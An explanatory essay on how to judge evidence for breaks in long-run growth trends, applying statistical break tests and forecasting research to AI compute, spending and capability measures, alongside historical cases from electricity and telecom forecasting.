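# Evidence standards for forecasting breaks from long-run trends in technology growth

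## What a break from a trend is, and why predicting one needs a standard

Forecasting by trend means measuring how fast a quantity has grown and assuming it will keep growing at that rate. Energy planners, economists and engineers have done this for decades. People who study artificial intelligence (AI) now do the same with the computing power that goes into AI systems, the money companies spend on it and the revenue they earn from it, all of which have grown very quickly for several years. A trend break is a lasting change in such a growth rate, upward or downward. It is hard to decide when there is enough evidence to forecast one, because someone can nearly always give a plausible reason why growth is about to slow or speed up, and the data usually cannot yet show whether that reason is right. An evidence standard is a rule, chosen beforehand, for how strong the case for a break must be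 before a forecaster predicts one.

### Trends and growth factors

A quantity follows a trend, in the sense used here, when it grows by roughly the same factor every year. A growth factor of 1.6 means growth of 60% a year, and a growth factor of 3 means tripling. If the quantity starts at X₀ and has growth factor g, then after t years it stands at

X(t) = X₀ × gᵗ

and taking logarithms of both sides gives

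log X(t) = log X₀ + t × log g.

The second equation describes a straight line with slope log g. This is how steady growth appears on a logarithmic scale, where the distance from 1 to 10 equals the distance from 10 to 100. Any change in the growth rate appears as a bend in the line.

A graph with an ordinary scale can hide a falling growth rate. Conversable Economist's *The Remarkable Persistence of Long-Run U.S. Growth* (2013) gives the example of an economy that starts at 100 and adds one unit every year for 200 years. Its graph is a straight line, but its growth rate falls from 1% in the first year to about a third of a percent in the last. At a steady 1%, it would have reached 731 instead of 300. The growth rate can fall even when the curve gets steeper. The squares 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 rise by more at each step, but MathBench's *Do ALL curves get "unbent" by taking the log?* (2007) lists their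 growth factors as 4, 2.25, 1.78 and 1.56, which fall each time. So spending or sales can rise by a record amount every year while their growth rate falls.

The baseline forecast is the straight line on the logarithmic scale, carried forward. A forecaster makes it before considering any argument for a break.

### What counts as a break

Suppose a series triples each year for two years, then grows by only 30% in the third. Nobody can tell from the numbers alone what has happened. The slow year may be a temporary deviation, caused by something like a strike or a late shipment of chips, after which the series returns to its old trend line. It may be a one-time drop in level, after which the series resumes tripling from a lower base, along a line parallel to the old one. It is a trend break only if growth stays at 30%.

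| Multiple of the starting value | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tripling throughout | 3 | 9 | 27 | 81 | 243 |
| Temporary deviation in year 3 | 3 | 9 | 11.7 | 81 | 243 |
| One-time drop in level in year 3 | 3 | 9 | 11.7 | 35 | 105 |
| Trend break after year 2 | 3 | 9 | 11.7 | 15 | 20 |
| Gradual slowing | 3 | 7.8 | 17 | 31 | 43 |

The three middle rows are identical up to year 3 and differ by a factor of twelve at year 5. In the last row, the growth factor falls by 0.4 a year, from 3 to 1.4. A forecaster who expects gradual slowing like this would describe it as a damped trend, in which the growth rate shrinks a little each period, rather than as a break, because it has no single date.

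Econometricians make similar distinctions. The statistical software company Estima distinguishes a "crash" (the level changes but the growth rate does not), a "join" (the growth rate changes but the level does not) and a "full break" (both change). Only the join and the full break are trend breaks in the sense used here. Perron (1989), in *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, examined 14 long-run American economic series and postwar quarterly national output. He found a sudden change of level in the long-run series at the crash of 1929, and a change of slope in postwar output at the oil price shock of 1973. After allowing for those two events, he could reject the hypothesis that every shock has a permanent effect for 11 of the 14 series and for postwar output. In those cases, ordinary fluctuations faded and the series returned to trend. His conclusion depends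 on treating 1929 and 1973 as events from outside the normal workings of the economy, an assumption that is easier to make in hindsight than at the time.

Upward deviations from a trend can mislead people just as badly. Traffic on the American Internet backbone roughly doubled each year in the early 1990s, grew far faster during 1995 and 1996, and then returned to doubling. In his talk *Internet growth myths*, Odlyzko, then a researcher at AT&T Labs, collected examples of people who were still repeating the 1995–96 rate years later. *Business Week* wrote in October 2000 that traffic was doubling every three months, and a former chairman of the US communications regulator gave much the same figure in a book. That rate would multiply traffic by 16 each year, while the true factor was about 2.

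### Why the date of a break matters so much

Five years of tripling multiply a quantity by 243. Two years of tripling followed by three years at 30% multiply it by 9 × 1.3³, or about 20. In general, if growth runs at factor g for k years out of T and at factor h for the rest, the total is

gᵏ × hᵀ⁻ᵏ

so moving the break by one year changes the answer by a factor of g/h. Here that is 3/1.3, or about 2.3. With the break after one, two, three or four years, the quantity ends at 8.6, 20, 46 or 105 times its starting value.

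When people say a boom is ending, they usually have a large slowdown in mind, and for a slowdown of that size, errors in measuring the trend do less harm than errors in dating the break. A forecaster who puts the growth factor at 2.8 when it is really 3 will predict 172 instead of 243 after five years, which is 29% too low. The estimate would have to be about 2.5 to produce as large an error as overlooking such a break one year before the end. But if growth only slips from a factor of 3 to a factor of 2.5, a year's error in the date changes the result by a factor of 1.2, and measuring the trend carefully helps about as much as guessing the date well.

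### Some terms for money and computing

Capital expenditure, or capex, is what a company spends on lasting assets such as data centres and chips. Free cash flow is cash from operations minus capex, so a profitable company can have negative free cash flow while it is building these assets. Run rate is recent revenue, usually one month's, scaled up to a year. Training compute is the amount of calculation used to build an AI model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications of numbers.

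When a company is growing fast, its run rate (the latest month's sales times twelve) is higher than the revenue it booked over the past year. A company with sales of $2 billion in December has a run rate of $24 billion, but if its monthly sales tripled over the year, it booked only about $15 billion. Someone who compares one year's booked revenue with the next year's run rate will see a jump in growth that never took place.

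*What will AI look like in 2030?*, a report that Google DeepMind commissioned from the research group Epoch AI, extends current trends to 2030. It projects computing clusters that cost over $100 billion each and can support training runs of about 10²⁹ FLOP. The largest AI cluster of 2020 would have needed more than 3,000 years for one such run. Projections this large lead many readers to suspect that a break must come first, and they make a wrong forecast in either direction more serious.

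### Two errors, and who pays for them

A forecaster can miss a break that comes or predict one that does not.

American electricity planners made the first mistake in the 1970s. Each year from 1974, the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC) published a projection of electricity demand. Nelson, Peck and Uhler (1989), in *The NERC Fan in Retrospect and Lessons for the Future*, found that these projections had been too high and that the projected growth rate had fallen with every edition. According to a chart from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL), utilities in 1977 expected demand to grow by 5.7% a year over the coming decade. They expected 3.4% by 1981 and, after about eight years of small cuts, 2.2% by 1985. The figure then stayed around 2%. Over ten years, demand grows by 74% at 5.7% a year but by only 22% at 2%.

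*NERC summary load forecasts*, National Economic Research Associates' retrospective study of the projections from 1974 to 1983, suggests that the forecasters did not foresee the economic slowdown, and that they either expected higher electricity prices to be temporary or underestimated how strongly customers would respond to them. If they expected the higher prices to be temporary, they mistook a lasting change for a temporary deviation.

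According to E3's *Large loads and data centers*, utilities had invested heavily in big power plants, and when demand flattened, households and businesses kept paying for the surplus through their bills. NREL's figures cover only the forecasts, not these costs. RMI, an energy research organisation, explains that forecasting too much demand is so costly when demand is flat because the extra plant may never be needed. While demand keeps rising, the same error only means that a plant opens a few years early.

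The telecom industry made the opposite error in the late 1990s, when it believed in an upward break that had already faded. Odlyzko estimates in *What caused the telecom crash* that the length of long-distance fibre in the United States grew fivefold between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001. Better optics let each fibre carry 100 times as much, so capacity rose about 500-fold while demand rose about fourfold. Telecom services kept growing, and the crash hit the suppliers and their investors.

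Extrapolating existing growth rates would have accurately forecast demand for long-distance bandwidth. According to figures that Odlyzko and his colleague Kerry Coffman published in 1998, Internet traffic took up 10% of that bandwidth at the end of 1997 and was doubling yearly. Private data lines took up 45% and were growing by 40% a year, and voice calls took up the other 45% and were growing by 10% a year. After four years at those rates, total demand would be 1.6 + 1.7 + 0.7 = 4.0 times its 1997 level, which agrees with Odlyzko's own figure for the growth in demand.

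Wrongly predicting a slowdown can cause a shortage. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact* (2026) warns that electricity forecasts that are too high make customers pay for needless investment, while forecasts that are too low raise the risk of blackouts. PPL Electric Utilities, which serves 1.5 million customers in Pennsylvania, projected in late 2025 that data centres would more than triple its peak demand by 2030. Fortune (2025) reported that the chief executive of the utility's parent company told analysts that the "near-term risk of overbuilding generation simply does not exist." He could point to contracts as evidence, often with financial commitments of tens of millions of dollars, though these sums are small compared with the cost of a large power station. A state legislator responded with a bill to give utility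 regulators more power to inspect how companies make such forecasts.

Breaks from trend also matter to AI regulators, because some rules apply only to models above a certain amount of training compute. Epoch AI dates the first notable model above 10²⁶ FLOP to February 2025 and, by extending current trends, expects around 30 by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. An agency that hires enough staff for 200 models wastes money if only 30 appear, and if it hires for 30 and 200 appear, it will leave most of them unexamined. Safety teams, who test models for dangerous abilities and build safeguards, face a similar problem, but a safeguard may be no use if it arrives after the model it was meant for. Expecting a slowdown that doesn't happen is therefore probably worse for them than failing to expect one that does.

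When one error would do more harm than the other, people have good reason to act differently on the same forecast. A grid planner who sees a one-in-five chance that data-centre demand will stall can ask for larger deposits, while a safety team with the same belief can carry on as if no stall were coming. Neither has any reason to change the estimate. But the forecast itself does involve a trade-off between the two errors. A forecaster who demands very strong evidence will raise few false alarms but recognise real breaks late, as the electricity planners did, while one who accepts weak evidence will catch more real breaks but also predict many that never happen. Setting the standard beforehand keeps forecasters from demanding more proof of the breaks they would rather not see.

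### "Nothing grows for ever"

The commonest argument for a break is that exponential growth always ends. It does. Growth that runs into a limit usually follows an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, which starts out exponential and flattens as it nears a ceiling. In the simplest version, the logistic curve, the growth rate at any moment is

r × (1 − X/K)

where r is the initial rate, X the present size and K the ceiling. When X is 1% of K, growth still runs at 99% of its initial rate, and no measurement of the past is likely to pick up the difference. The curve bends visibly only when X has become a sizeable fraction of K, and the slogan contains no value for K.

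Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a 2026 blog essay, lists forecasters who knew that a trend had to flatten and guessed that it would do so immediately. United Nations demographers repeatedly projected that falling birth rates were about to level off, but the rates kept falling. Forecasts in the yearly *World Energy Outlook* repeatedly showed solar installation leveling off, but it kept growing. Early in 2026, a team from the Wharton business school fitted curves to a graph from METR, a group that measures how long a task AI systems can complete. The team predicted a flattening, but the next model released did not fit that prediction. The essay's cases were chosen to make a point, so they don't show how often such forecasts fail, but they do show that a true statement about the long run can be useless for predicting the next year.

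For a quantity that triples every year, even a rough estimate of the ceiling K narrows the date of the bend considerably, because raising K tenfold delays the bend by only about two years. A two-year difference is still large enough to change the outcome by a factor of five in the example of the break from tripling to 30%. An epidemiologist who knows how fast a disease spreads and how many people can catch it can estimate the ceiling. So could engineers who knew how to calculate that a ramjet's top speed is about 3,500 km/h. But the airspeed record had already passed the limits of propellers and turbojets, because a new kind of engine replaced the old one each time. It stopped at the ramjet's limit because no government or company wanted to pay for the next engine.

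## Measuring the trend before predicting its end

A baseline forecast extends a past trend, so the forecaster first has to choose a data series, a group of companies, a unit and a start date. Any of these choices can create a false break in the trend or hide a real one. Forecasters should make these choices and set the evidence standard before they see the graph, because afterwards they can usually find a start date that supports the answer they want.

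### Choosing the series and the companies

AI companies' spending on chips, the computing power those chips supply, and the revenue the companies earn from it are related, but they grow at different rates. In October 2026, the market research firm TrendForce forecast that capital spending by nine large cloud companies would grow by 60% in 2027, to over $1.5 trillion, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. 金融界's *2027年全球前九大超大型云端服务供应商资本支出总额有望突破1.5万亿美元* (2026) adds that TrendForce expected the value of AI servers produced to grow by more than 90% in the same year. By these forecasts, using the growth of cloud budgets to estimate the growth of AI hardware would give a figure that is far too low.

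The nine companies are Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. If one of them rents computing power from a smaller firm instead of building a data centre, the construction cost moves to a company outside the list. The nine companies' combined spending would then slow even though total construction had not changed. A list of today's biggest spenders also tends to exaggerate past growth, because companies get onto it by increasing their spending.

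Forecasters of AI abilities face a similar choice between test results and records of real work. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human expert time, that an AI system completes half the time. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares it with OpenAI's data on its own research work. The length of task that OpenAI's systems could handle with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. Five months is too short to establish a long-run rate, but the gap is a good reason not to forecast the automation of research from test results alone.

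### Separating price from quantity

Growth in spending combines growth in quantity with growth in price:

g(spending) = g(quantity) × g(price)

If spending grows by 60% while equipment prices rise by 20%, companies receive only 1.6/1.2 = 1.33 times as much equipment.

TrendForce raised its forecast for growth in the nine companies' 2027 spending from 50% to 60%. According to 金融界, it did so mainly because it expected complete systems to cost more, because component shortages were pushing up quotes, and because some suppliers wanted payment in advance. None of these reasons means that the companies will receive more machines. Prices 6.7% higher would alone lift the growth factor from 1.5 to 1.6. 金融界 labels its text as AI-generated, so the explanation is less certain than the growth figures, which Telecompaper also reports.

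Advance payments alone can bend a spending trend. Suppose a company plans to spend 100, 150 and 225 in three successive years, growing 50% a year. If a supplier asks it to pay 10 of the third year's bill in the second year, its spending becomes 100, 160 and 215. Growth then appears to speed up to 60% and fall to 34%, even though every machine arrives on its original date.

Falling prices have the opposite effect, because computing power grows faster than spending. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) treats the growth of "effective" training compute as the product of three factors: growing investment, more calculation per dollar, and better algorithms and data. With illustrative factors of 2, 1.4 and 2, effective compute would grow 5.6-fold a year. If investment stopped growing, it would still grow 2.8-fold a year. So a forecaster who expects spending to stall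 should not forecast the same stall in the abilities it pays for.

### Choosing the unit

Some units force a series to flatten. A test score can't go above 100%, so its growth must slow as it gets close. But if a system's success rate rises from 90% to 99% and then to 99.9%, its error rate falls tenfold each time. Fogelson and colleagues argue that, for small error rates, the logarithm of 1 divided by the error rate should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. They estimate that halving the error rate takes roughly 90 times as much compute. Results that follow this straight line would still flatten if plotted as success rates.

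OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the success rate of the company's systems on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. The rate doubled in seven months, but it can double only once more, to 92%, so that doubling time can't be extrapolated for years. One alternative is to track the odds, the ratio of successes to failures, which have no upper limit and rose from 0.30 to 0.85 over the same period.

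Time horizons have no ceiling either, but they depend on the success rate the forecaster picks. When METR measured Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, its time horizon was slightly above the earlier trend at 50% success. Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it was almost exactly on trend at 80% success. A claim that growth has sped up is more convincing if it holds at more than one success rate.

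### Choosing the start date

METR's January table (2026) gives very different doubling times for the same series, depending on where the trend line starts. The growth factors below follow from those doubling times.

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth factor per year | Growth over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 | 13-fold |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 | 48-fold |
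| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 | 290-fold |

After two years, with no change in trend assumed, the fastest of these baselines is about 22 times as high as the slowest. The table also shows what happened when METR added longer tasks to its test and removed flawed ones. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, while the figure since 2019 barely changed.

A long window averages out chance variation between individual models, but mixes old growth rates with the current one. A short window follows recent growth more closely, but depends heavily on a few points, which can be very uncertain. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is 13 times the bottom, a difference of 3.7 doublings, or about eleven months of growth even at the fastest rate in the table. Lee (2026) concluded in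 *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 might be a statistical artifact.

In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its calculations, so the January doubling times are not its final figures. In May, it added a warning to its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. On 20 November 2026, it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). One of the new tasks asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful.

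Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that the best models can now complete tasks that would take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months. This is about 110 days, or tenfold growth a year, and falls between the January figures for models since 2023 and since 2024. The figure is second-hand, and it is hard to compare with the others because it has no start date.

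METR draws a straight line on a logarithmic scale because that line fitted much better than a linear or hyperbolic curve for models released between early 2019 and March 2025. METR also rejected the logistic curve, because the data showed no slowing from which to estimate a ceiling.

### The Chow test

Anyone who starts the METR trend line in 2024 implicitly accepts that the growth rate changed around then. The standard test for such a change, which the economist Gregory Chow published in 1960, compares one line through all the data with two lines, one on each side of the suspected break.

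The forecaster begins by taking logarithms and fitting a single straight line to all n points. The vertical distance from a point to the line is its residual. Squaring the residuals and adding them up gives a total, S₁. Next, the forecaster splits the data at the suspected date, fits a line to each part, and adds up the squared residuals from both to get S₂. This total can't be larger than S₁, since two lines always fit at least as well as one. The question is whether the improvement is bigger than chance would produce, and the F-statistic measures that:

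F = [(S₁ − S₂) / 2] ÷ [S₂ / (n − 4)]

The 2 is the number of coefficients that the second line adds, an intercept and a slope, and the 4 is the total number in the two-line version. If there was no break and the points scatter randomly and independently around one line, F is usually close to 1, and with 17 points it exceeds 3.8 only 5% of the time. The usual critical value is therefore 3.8.

Independence is a strong assumption for AI models. Successive models share data, methods and staff, so several good ones may come in a row and look like a bend in the trend. The true rate of false alarms is then higher than 5%.

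### Searching for the date

The critical value of 3.8 applies only if the date was chosen without looking at the data, for example because of a known event such as the 1973 oil price shock. More often, someone sees a bend in a graph and tests the date where it looks sharpest. If a forecaster tested twelve dates and the tests were independent, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. Tests of neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the real figure is lower, but still well above 5%.

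The sup-F test accounts for the search for a break date. The forecaster calculates F at every possible date, keeps the largest value, and compares it with the largest values that occur when there is no break. The econometrician Donald Andrews derived critical values for this test in 1993, for long series. For a short series, a computer can generate thousands of artificial series without a break, search each one in the same way, and record the highest F. The forecaster has to leave out dates very close to either end, because a line through two points always fits perfectly.

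Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the approach in 1998 to series with several breaks at unknown dates. For each number of breaks, a computer finds the dates that minimize the sum of squared residuals. The forecaster then tests one break against none, two against one, and so on, using critical values that account for the search, and stops when another break doesn't significantly improve the fit. Every segment needs a minimum length, so a series of 15 or 20 points has room for very few breaks.

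Even when a test finds a break, the new growth rate may be hard to measure. If n points are spread evenly over T years, and their typical distance from the line is σ, the standard error of the slope is approximately

σ × √12 / (T × √n)

Halving the window halves both its length T and the number of data points n, which makes the error in the estimated growth rate about 2.8 (2 × √2) times as large. If only the last third of a series follows the new trend, the error is about five times as large as it would be for the whole series. The growth rate since the break, which forecasters care about most, is therefore usually the one they know least precisely.

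### A break in December 2025

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) applied this kind of search to a measure of how well AI models design experiments. In eight machine-learning tasks, the model under test chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while a second AI system, the same one in every run, wrote and ran the code. Each run had 40 hours of computing on one Nvidia H100 chip. The researchers recruited 24 human experts and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard. A model's compute multiplier is the computing time the best human attempt needed to reach a given score, divided by the time the model needed. GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, reached 2.30, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37.

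A single line through the logarithms of these multipliers fits poorly. Models in the middle of the period fall below the line and those at both ends fall above it, as they would if growth had been slow and then fast. Jaffe and Sherburn tried every release date that left at least three models on each side as the breakpoint. The F-statistic was largest, at 26.5, for 11 December 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2. Before that date, the multiplier doubled every 14.0 months (95% interval 6.6 to 54). From then on, it doubled every 3.0 months (1.7 to 5.0).

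They do not state how many models lie on each side, but their results table gives six before GPT-5.2 and eleven from GPT-5.2 onwards. A rough check of the F-statistic is possible from their published figures. One line leaves 18% of the variation unexplained and two lines leave 4%, so

F = [(0.18 − 0.04) / 2] ÷ [0.04 / 13] ≈ 23

which agrees with 26.5 once rounding is taken into account.

Jaffe and Sherburn corrected for the search by generating 3,000 series from the single line and its residuals and repeating the whole search on each. Fewer than one in a thousand produced so large an F. This correction matters most clearly for their second measure, the quality of a model's final result regardless of how much computing it used. Its largest F was 7.2, also in December 2025. If the date had been picked in advance, the chance of an F that large with 17 points and no break would be about 0.8%,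 and most researchers would report a break. After the correction, the chance is 12%, so they kept a single line for this measure, with a doubling time of 14.6 months.

The same runs show a sharp break in efficiency but no clear break in the quality of results. Efficiency is the right measure for estimating how far AI could stretch a fixed supply of chips, but reporting it as a general fivefold acceleration in research ability would be a mistake.

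The date of the break is less certain than its existence. When the researchers repeatedly resampled their tasks and runs, the break fell at GPT-5.2 in 48% of samples and at GPT-5.4, a later model, in 20%. The growth rate is even less certain, since a doubling time of 5.0 months means growth by a factor of 5 a year and one of 1.7 months means a factor of over 130. However, the intervals before and after the break do not overlap, and the result held under most changes to the method. Without the two newest models, the doubling time stayed at 3.0 months, although only 82% of samples then showed a break. Fitting two separate lines also allows a sudden jump in level, but forcing the lines to meet still gave a doubling time of 2.5 months, so a jump alone does not explain the result.

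Data from eleven models over about nine months make it very likely that this multiplier's growth rate changed, but they are too limited to show whether the new rate is closer to 5 or 100 a year. All eight tasks are also easy to score, and progress may have been different on research problems without a clear score.

### Comparing other measures

Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration in its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. The best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than the previous rate of roughly 8 points a year. A later Epoch estimate, with data up to September 2026, puts growth since September 2024 at 14 points a year, so the index shows no sign of a second acceleration in December 2025.

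The TasteVal results do not contradict Epoch's date. Only two of the models in the TasteVal trend came out before the autumn of 2024, and the search required at least three before a break, so it could not have found a break in April 2024. Jaffe and Sherburn also plotted their multiplier against Epoch's index instead of time. The multiplier doubled with every 15.7 points on the index before GPT-5.2 and every 4.6 points afterwards. Faster growth in general ability therefore can't account for the December break, and some part of the ability to design experiments improved faster than the rest.

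Studies may differ partly because they use different rules for accepting a break. Epoch AI compared several shapes for the growth of AI abilities, including a single line, separate lines for reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) and others, and smoothly accelerating curves. For the version with a possible breakpoint, it used the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which favors a better fit but adds a fixed penalty for each extra coefficient. The BIC can be more lenient than a sup-F test on a short series. For TasteVal's measure of final quality, allowing a break improves the BIC's fit term by about 12.7 and adds about 8.5 in penalties, counting the break date as a coefficient, so the break would have passed under the BIC even though it did not pass the researchers' own test.

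A METR study of Anthropic found an acceleration close to TasteVal's date. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that scores on Anthropic's own index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). An earlier estimate, without the newest unreleased models, was 1.7. METR warned that growth in the comparison period might have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the speed-up. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders cannot fully check the result.

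The choice of models can affect whether the data show a trend break or a one-time jump in level, as well as the size of that estimate. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi accepts that the public models alone could fit a one-time jump at Mythos, an Anthropic model from the spring of 2026, but he thinks the unreleased models rule this out. If he is right, people outside Anthropic could not have distinguished the two, however good their statistics were.

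### Detecting a past break and predicting a future one

All these tests need data from after the break. TasteVal's search required three models on each side of a break, so it could not place one at either of its two newest models and could not have detected a slowdown that began with the latest release. Finding no break is therefore weak evidence that growth will continue, particularly when the newest points are the noisiest.

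Detecting a break changes the baseline forecast because it gives the forecaster a reason to extend the newer trend, but it doesn't show how long that trend will last. Jaffe and Sherburn show how much this matters by putting their post-break rate into the AI Futures Model, a simulation of future AI progress. With one forecaster's other assumptions, the median arrival date for AI far beyond human ability moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation and not a forecast, because it assumes that a rate observed for less than a year will continue.

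Among 540 submissions classified by an AI model, none contained a component that was new to the research literature. The better models mostly combined or adapted known methods. Growth may slow if further progress needs original ideas. No test on the existing multipliers can show whether it will, because that depends on how much improvement known methods can still provide and on whether models learn to go beyond them.

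## How far past growth should be trusted by default

Before considering arguments about chips, money or customers, a forecaster needs a default for how much of the past growth to project and how wide a margin of error to use. Researchers have tested defaults on thousands of business and economic series and on the costs of dozens of technologies. Their results are a good guide for slow-growing series but a rougher one for a quantity that triples every year.

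### The Golden Rule of Forecasting

In *Golden rule of forecasting*, Armstrong, Green and Graefe (2015) summarized decades of forecasting research in one rule, which is to be conservative. They define a conservative forecast as one that agrees with cumulative knowledge about the situation and about forecasting methods. They derived 28 guidelines from this definition, such as combining independent forecasts and using the longest relevant data series. Of the 105 papers they found with experimental comparisons, 102 supported the guidelines. Following a guideline cut forecast error by 31% on average.

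That average gives every guideline the same weight, regardless of how many papers support it. The two largest reductions, both 64%, each come from a single paper, and seven guidelines had no comparative evidence. Most of the 28 guidelines are not about trends, so the "two-fifths" figure does not measure how much extending a trend too far worsens a forecast.

### When to damp a trend

To damp a trend, a forecaster takes the current yearly growth factor g and multiplies its logarithm by φ, a number between 0 and 1, every year. After h years, the quantity will have grown by

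g^(φ + φ² + … + φʰ)

With φ = 1 this is the baseline forecast, and with φ = 0 the quantity stays at its current value. If g is 3 and φ is 0.9, the exponent for four years is 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 + 0.66 = 3.1, so the forecast is about 30 times the starting value instead of 81. The exponent cannot exceed φ/(1 − φ), which is 9 here. A forecaster who chooses φ = 0.9 is therefore predicting that all future growth will add up to nine years' worth at today's rate.

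Four of the guidelines of Armstrong and colleagues concern damping.

| Condition | Advice | Average cut in error |
|---|---|---|
| The series is variable or unstable | Damp the trend | 12% (eight papers) |
| The trend conflicts with its known causes | Damp heavily, towards no change | 31% (one paper) |
| The forecast reaches further ahead than the data reach back | Damp towards zero, and average with similar series | 43% (one paper) |
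| The short-term and long-term trends point in different directions | Damp towards the long-term trend | No evidence |

The 43% comes from a study that predicted the first-year sales of new medicines from 13 weeks of data. The method that did well in that study averaged the growth of similar products, which is not the same as damping.

Armstrong and colleagues also describe trends that a forecaster should not damp. Their example is Moore's law, the doubling of computer performance roughly every two years. It had held for more than half a century, and they expected its causes to persist. Without strong evidence that those causes had changed, a forecast of slower progress would have contradicted what people knew, so it would not have been conservative in their sense. It is also not conservative to damp a trend that a known change, such as the removal of a tariff or a much better product, is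 about to speed up. A five-year forecast of AI revenue from three years of sales, however, meets the third condition in the table, so the default under these guidelines is to damp it.

Much of the evidence for damping comes from the M-competitions, which Spyros Makridakis began around 1980. The organisers withhold the latest part of each series and compare how well different methods forecast it. The eight papers behind the 12% figure include reports on these competitions, and damping improved accuracy in all but one. An earlier review by Armstrong put the gain at about 4.6%, so the estimate depends a good deal on how it is calculated. Everette Gardner, who did much of the research on damping, concluded in 2006 that it was "still difficult to beat the application of a damped trend to every time series."

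Damping with φ = 0.9 lowers a four-year forecast by only about 4% for sales that grow by 5% a year, but by 63% for a quantity that triples every year. The competitions showed that mild damping is generally sensible, but they mostly used business and economic series, so their results do not establish which φ suits AI spending.

### An objection to the rule

In *Is there a Golden Rule?*, Fildes and Petropoulos (2015) objected that the rule "be conservative" describes the average situation and that forecasters should not apply it automatically. They tested several methods on 998 monthly series from the third M-competition. A damped trend, applied after removing seasonal swings, had the smallest error overall. ARIMA, a family of models that predict a series from its own recent values and errors, came second. On stable series, where the ranking of the methods changed little over time, ARIMA did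 about 35% better than simpler methods such as exponential smoothing, which averages past values and gives recent ones the most weight. A forecaster who took "be conservative" to mean "use the simplest method" would have lost that accuracy, but could have kept it by checking beforehand which methods had worked on each series.

Green, Armstrong and Graefe (2015), in *Golden rule of forecasting rearticulated*, replied that the damped trend satisfies most of the relevant guidelines and beat ARIMA in all eight of Fildes and Petropoulos's groups of series. They added that the golden rule already requires forecasters to study a problem's conditions before choosing a method.

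The reply is right about damping, and the critics' own results support it. But it makes the rule very hard to test on the wider question, because if a conservative forecast is whatever agrees with all relevant knowledge, then any method that succeeds after careful study counts as conservative. The individual guidelines are easier to test, but the evidence for them is uneven. Gardner had reservations about three of the four in the table, all except the advice to damp unstable series. Green and colleagues agreed that more research would help but saw no reason to wait for it.

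### How errors grow with the horizon

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested simple extrapolation on the unit costs of technologies, from transistors to acrylic fibre. They collected 66 series and kept the 53 that showed a statistically significant improvement. Their basic model is a random walk with drift:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here y is the logarithm of the cost, μ is the average yearly change (the drift), and n is a random shock with standard deviation K. In this model, every shock permanently changes the level but not the growth rate. The forecaster should therefore start from the latest value, even if it is far from a line through the older data.

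Two things make the forecast uncertain. Over a horizon of τ years, τ independent shocks accumulate, and their variances add up to K²τ. The forecaster also has to estimate the drift by averaging m past yearly changes. The variance of that average is K²/m, and because any mistake in it repeats every year, it adds K²τ²/m to the variance of the forecast. The total is

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

For a four-year forecast based on 15 yearly changes, the expression in brackets is 4 + 16/15, or about 5.1. With only 3 yearly changes, it is 4 + 16/3, or about 9.3. If K is 0.2, the growth factor in a typical year is roughly 20% above or below its average, and the standard error is 0.2 × √5.1 = 0.45 with the longer record and 0.2 × √9.3 = 0.61 with the shorter one. If the central forecast is 100, the result should fall between about 64 and 157 two times in three with the longer record, and between about 54 and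 184 with the shorter one.

No amount of past data can reduce the first term, τ. The second term exceeds τ once the forecast horizon is longer than the data record, which is a mathematical reason to distrust such forecasts.

A short record also makes it hard to know how volatile a series is. When the forecaster estimates K from the same m changes, the expected squared error, in units of the estimated variance, is multiplied by (m − 1)/(m − 3). With 15 changes, this factor is 1.17. With three, the denominator is zero and the expected error is infinite, because three changes can be almost identical by chance and make a series look far steadier than it is. Three years of smooth growth in AI revenue would therefore be poor evidence that the next three will be smooth.

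Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by forecasting from each past date in their data. They estimated the drift from the previous five yearly changes and made 6,391 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon much as predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as the formula implies. Farmer and Lafond attribute this to shocks not being independent, since a good or bad year tends to be followed by another like it. Doubling the variance in the example widens the range from 64–157 to about 53–189 for the longer record, and from 54–184 to about 42–237 for the shorter one.

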